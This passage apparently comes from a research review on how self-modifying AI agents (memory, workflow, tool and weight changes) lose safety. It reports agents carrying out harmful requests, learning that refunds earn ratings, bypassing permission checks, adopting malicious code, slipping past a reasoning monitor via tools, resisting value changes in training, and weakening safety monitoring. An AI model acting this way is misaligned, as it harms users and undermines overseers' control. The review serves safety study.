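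To test memory, researchers had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems and write down strategies for later use. To test workflow, they had an optimisation program rearrange the steps another agent used to solve coding tasks. They gave both agents harmful coding requests before and after these changes, and again after adding a short safety instruction.

| Measure | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
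|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The added instruction recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals in each case. For memory, the instruction was to treat the agent's notes as references and have the agent make its own decision. The new workflow produced three solutions and combined them. This had looked harmless, but the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous.

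An agent can also learn the wrong measure of success from its memory. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its behaviour had become far less safe. In 40 hand-written cases of this kind, seven models acted against the interests of users or employers 71.8 per cent of the time on average, and never did so without the memory. Telling them to treat the memory only as a reference reduced this to 51.4 per cent. Because the researchers wrote these memories, the figures measure how strongly a misleading record affects an agent, not how often an agent would acquire one.

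Changes to the weights had a slower effect. Shao and colleagues examined models that train on tasks they generate themselves. All the models they tested became less safe, and two that they followed through 200 training steps declined gradually. One computer-use agent lost the ability to refuse harmful instructions and began to click on phishing links it had previously avoided. Later safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

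The tool results are harder to interpret. Eight models each built a tool during a harmless task and reused it in a riskier one, where on average 65.5 per cent of the results were unsafe. The study does not show how many of the same mistakes the models would have made by writing fresh code. In a separate test, agents considered adopting public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, and the best model refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. When instructed to check for danger first, that model refused 69 per cent of the time. This suggests that the agents could often recognise the danger but did not look for it.

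### Comparing agents with and without self-changes

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison by running each self-modifying agent alongside an otherwise identical one that could not modify itself. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to emails, finances, health records and other files. The self-modifying agent first completed ordinary tasks and could change its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then prevented further changes and gave both agents new tasks, all of which they could complete safely.

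In the final set of 720 tests, the self-modifying agents completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the unmodified agents. The self-modifying agents behaved unsafely in 43.9 per cent of the tests. The unmodified agents never did, because the researchers had chosen tests in which they behaved safely. The researchers had also repeatedly reworded the tasks to find cases where the self-modifying agents failed.

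A fairer comparison uses every version of the tasks that the search produced. Each type of agent made 3,435 attempts. The self-modifying agents failed 1,105 times, or 32 per cent, and the others 833 times, or 24 per cent. Both types failed on the same 591 attempts, only the self-modifying agents failed on another 514, and only the others failed on another 242. Self-modification therefore seems to have made failures more common, though by much less than the headline figures suggest. Even this comparison is not neutral, because the search targeted failures by only one type of agent. One of the three tested models, Kimi K2.5, was also the judge throughout.

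The failures show how a change that is useful in one setting can do harm in another. Rules that an agent worded with "always" or "in all future tasks" tended to override its original safety instructions. One agent built a tool that removed private details from a document only when asked, although the tool should have removed them by default. Tools led to failures most often, in 56 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 39 per cent for instructions and 37 per cent for memory.

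Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and blocks responses that look unsafe. On test cases from Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the failures that came from instructions or memory but only 55 per cent of those that came from tools. When the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning can look harmless until the agent uses the tool.

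### Why unsafe versions stay in use

A faulty version can keep running even after the fault is found. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with programs that must check for permission before acting. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run, while the models themselves stayed the same.

In one example, a change in the environment makes an acceptable self-change unsafe. The original program checks permission before every action. An edited version saves time by storing the result and checking again only when the permission's version number changes, and it passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permissions, which someone higher in the chain of delegation can withdraw without changing that number. The edited program keeps acting after permission is withdrawn, while the slower original remains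 correct.

After new rules of this kind, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol edited became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often failed to do work they were allowed to do, and Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct.

The researchers then tested how two existing self-improvement frameworks respond to such a change. Both keep an archive of past programs and choose among them by their recorded scores. In 22 of 48 runs, scores from before the change kept an unsafe program in use, although each archive contained a correct alternative. Retesting the archived programs and updating their scores made the selected program correct on the standard tests in all 48 runs. Three of these programs still acted without permission in separate tests that combined events in new ways.

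Faulty programs also survived because a common rule keeps the current program running when it and all proposed replacements fail the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair the same 42 faulty programs, proposing two repairs per program. In 14 of these 84 attempts, both repairs failed. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one running in all 14 cases, while returning to the original gave a safe one each time.

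Fewer programs also stayed unsafe when the models edited the original version instead of the faulty one. Three other models worked on the same 42 faulty programs for six rounds. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty version, compared with only one when they edited the original. The difference came largely from Qwen3 Coder, which was much worse at repairing faulty code than at improving correct code.

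Programs that had to pass the full set of tests before use ended up correct and still saved an average of more than 43 per cent of the original running cost, not counting the cost of testing. But Zhang and colleagues began with a correct original and a precise statement of what each program could do, and designers often lack these. If the goal itself is wrong, returning to the original also brings back the mistake.

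Pu and colleagues describe a case in which further improvement did not remove a fault. In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026), one agent wrote the instructions for another. Some tasks used security certificates that nobody had independently verified, and the first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks without such certificates. The tasks rewarded working code, so they gave the agent no reason to remove the instruction. Pu and colleagues also cite a survey by Chen and colleagues (2026) that found little evidence so far of successful repair across successive versions of a system.

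### An attempt to measure and limit drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to stop self-improvement before it went too far. The language model Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its answers to 189 problems in programming, mathematics and factual accuracy. After each round, the system compared the new answer with the first one and calculated a "goal drift index":

index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the overall distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in format + 0.12 × change in vocabulary.

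The process stopped if the index passed 0.44, if an answer broke all of its constraints, or if quality seemed likely to fall back. It also stopped when the answers no longer improved.

Quality rose by 18.3 per cent in programming and 16.8 per cent in mathematics, with no constraint violations. On the factual questions it rose by only 3.8 per cent, and there were 170 violations, more than half of them fabricated claims. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas.

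These results do not show that the safeguard worked, because the researchers never ran the same process without it. They assume that an unmonitored system would have drifted more. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of problems that reached a stable answer, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

A more basic limitation is that the index measures changes in answers, not goals. Correcting a bad mistake raises the index because the new answer differs from the old one, while a small edit that reverses the meaning of a safety warning may barely change the index. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting model has the wrong values, low drift only means that it has kept them.

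### Drift compared with deliberate change

Most of the agents in these experiments never judged changes to themselves by their present goals, although the theory of goal preservation assumes that agents do. The trading agents drifted as their context grew, without choosing to. The customer-service agent recorded a lesson about refunds, and the permission-checking programs survived because of old test scores. These results are therefore consistent with the theorem about agents that foresee their own changes, but they show that its conditions often fail in practice and that an agent can lose a goal without evaluating the loss.

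There is much less evidence about agents that deliberately change or protect their goals. Some models kept pursuing profit after Menon and colleagues rewrote their instructions. An agent defending its goal would behave this way, but so would a model copying its own earlier trades. Arike and colleagues cite a finding by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) that some models have acted to keep training from changing their values.

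An agent can also undermine correction while its goal stays the same. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that in two cases its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

To test the theory directly, researchers would have to give an agent a goal, let it edit the text that states the goal, and tell it accurately what each edit would do. Stroganov came closest, but his models began with an empty prompt, so they had no assigned goal to keep or give up.
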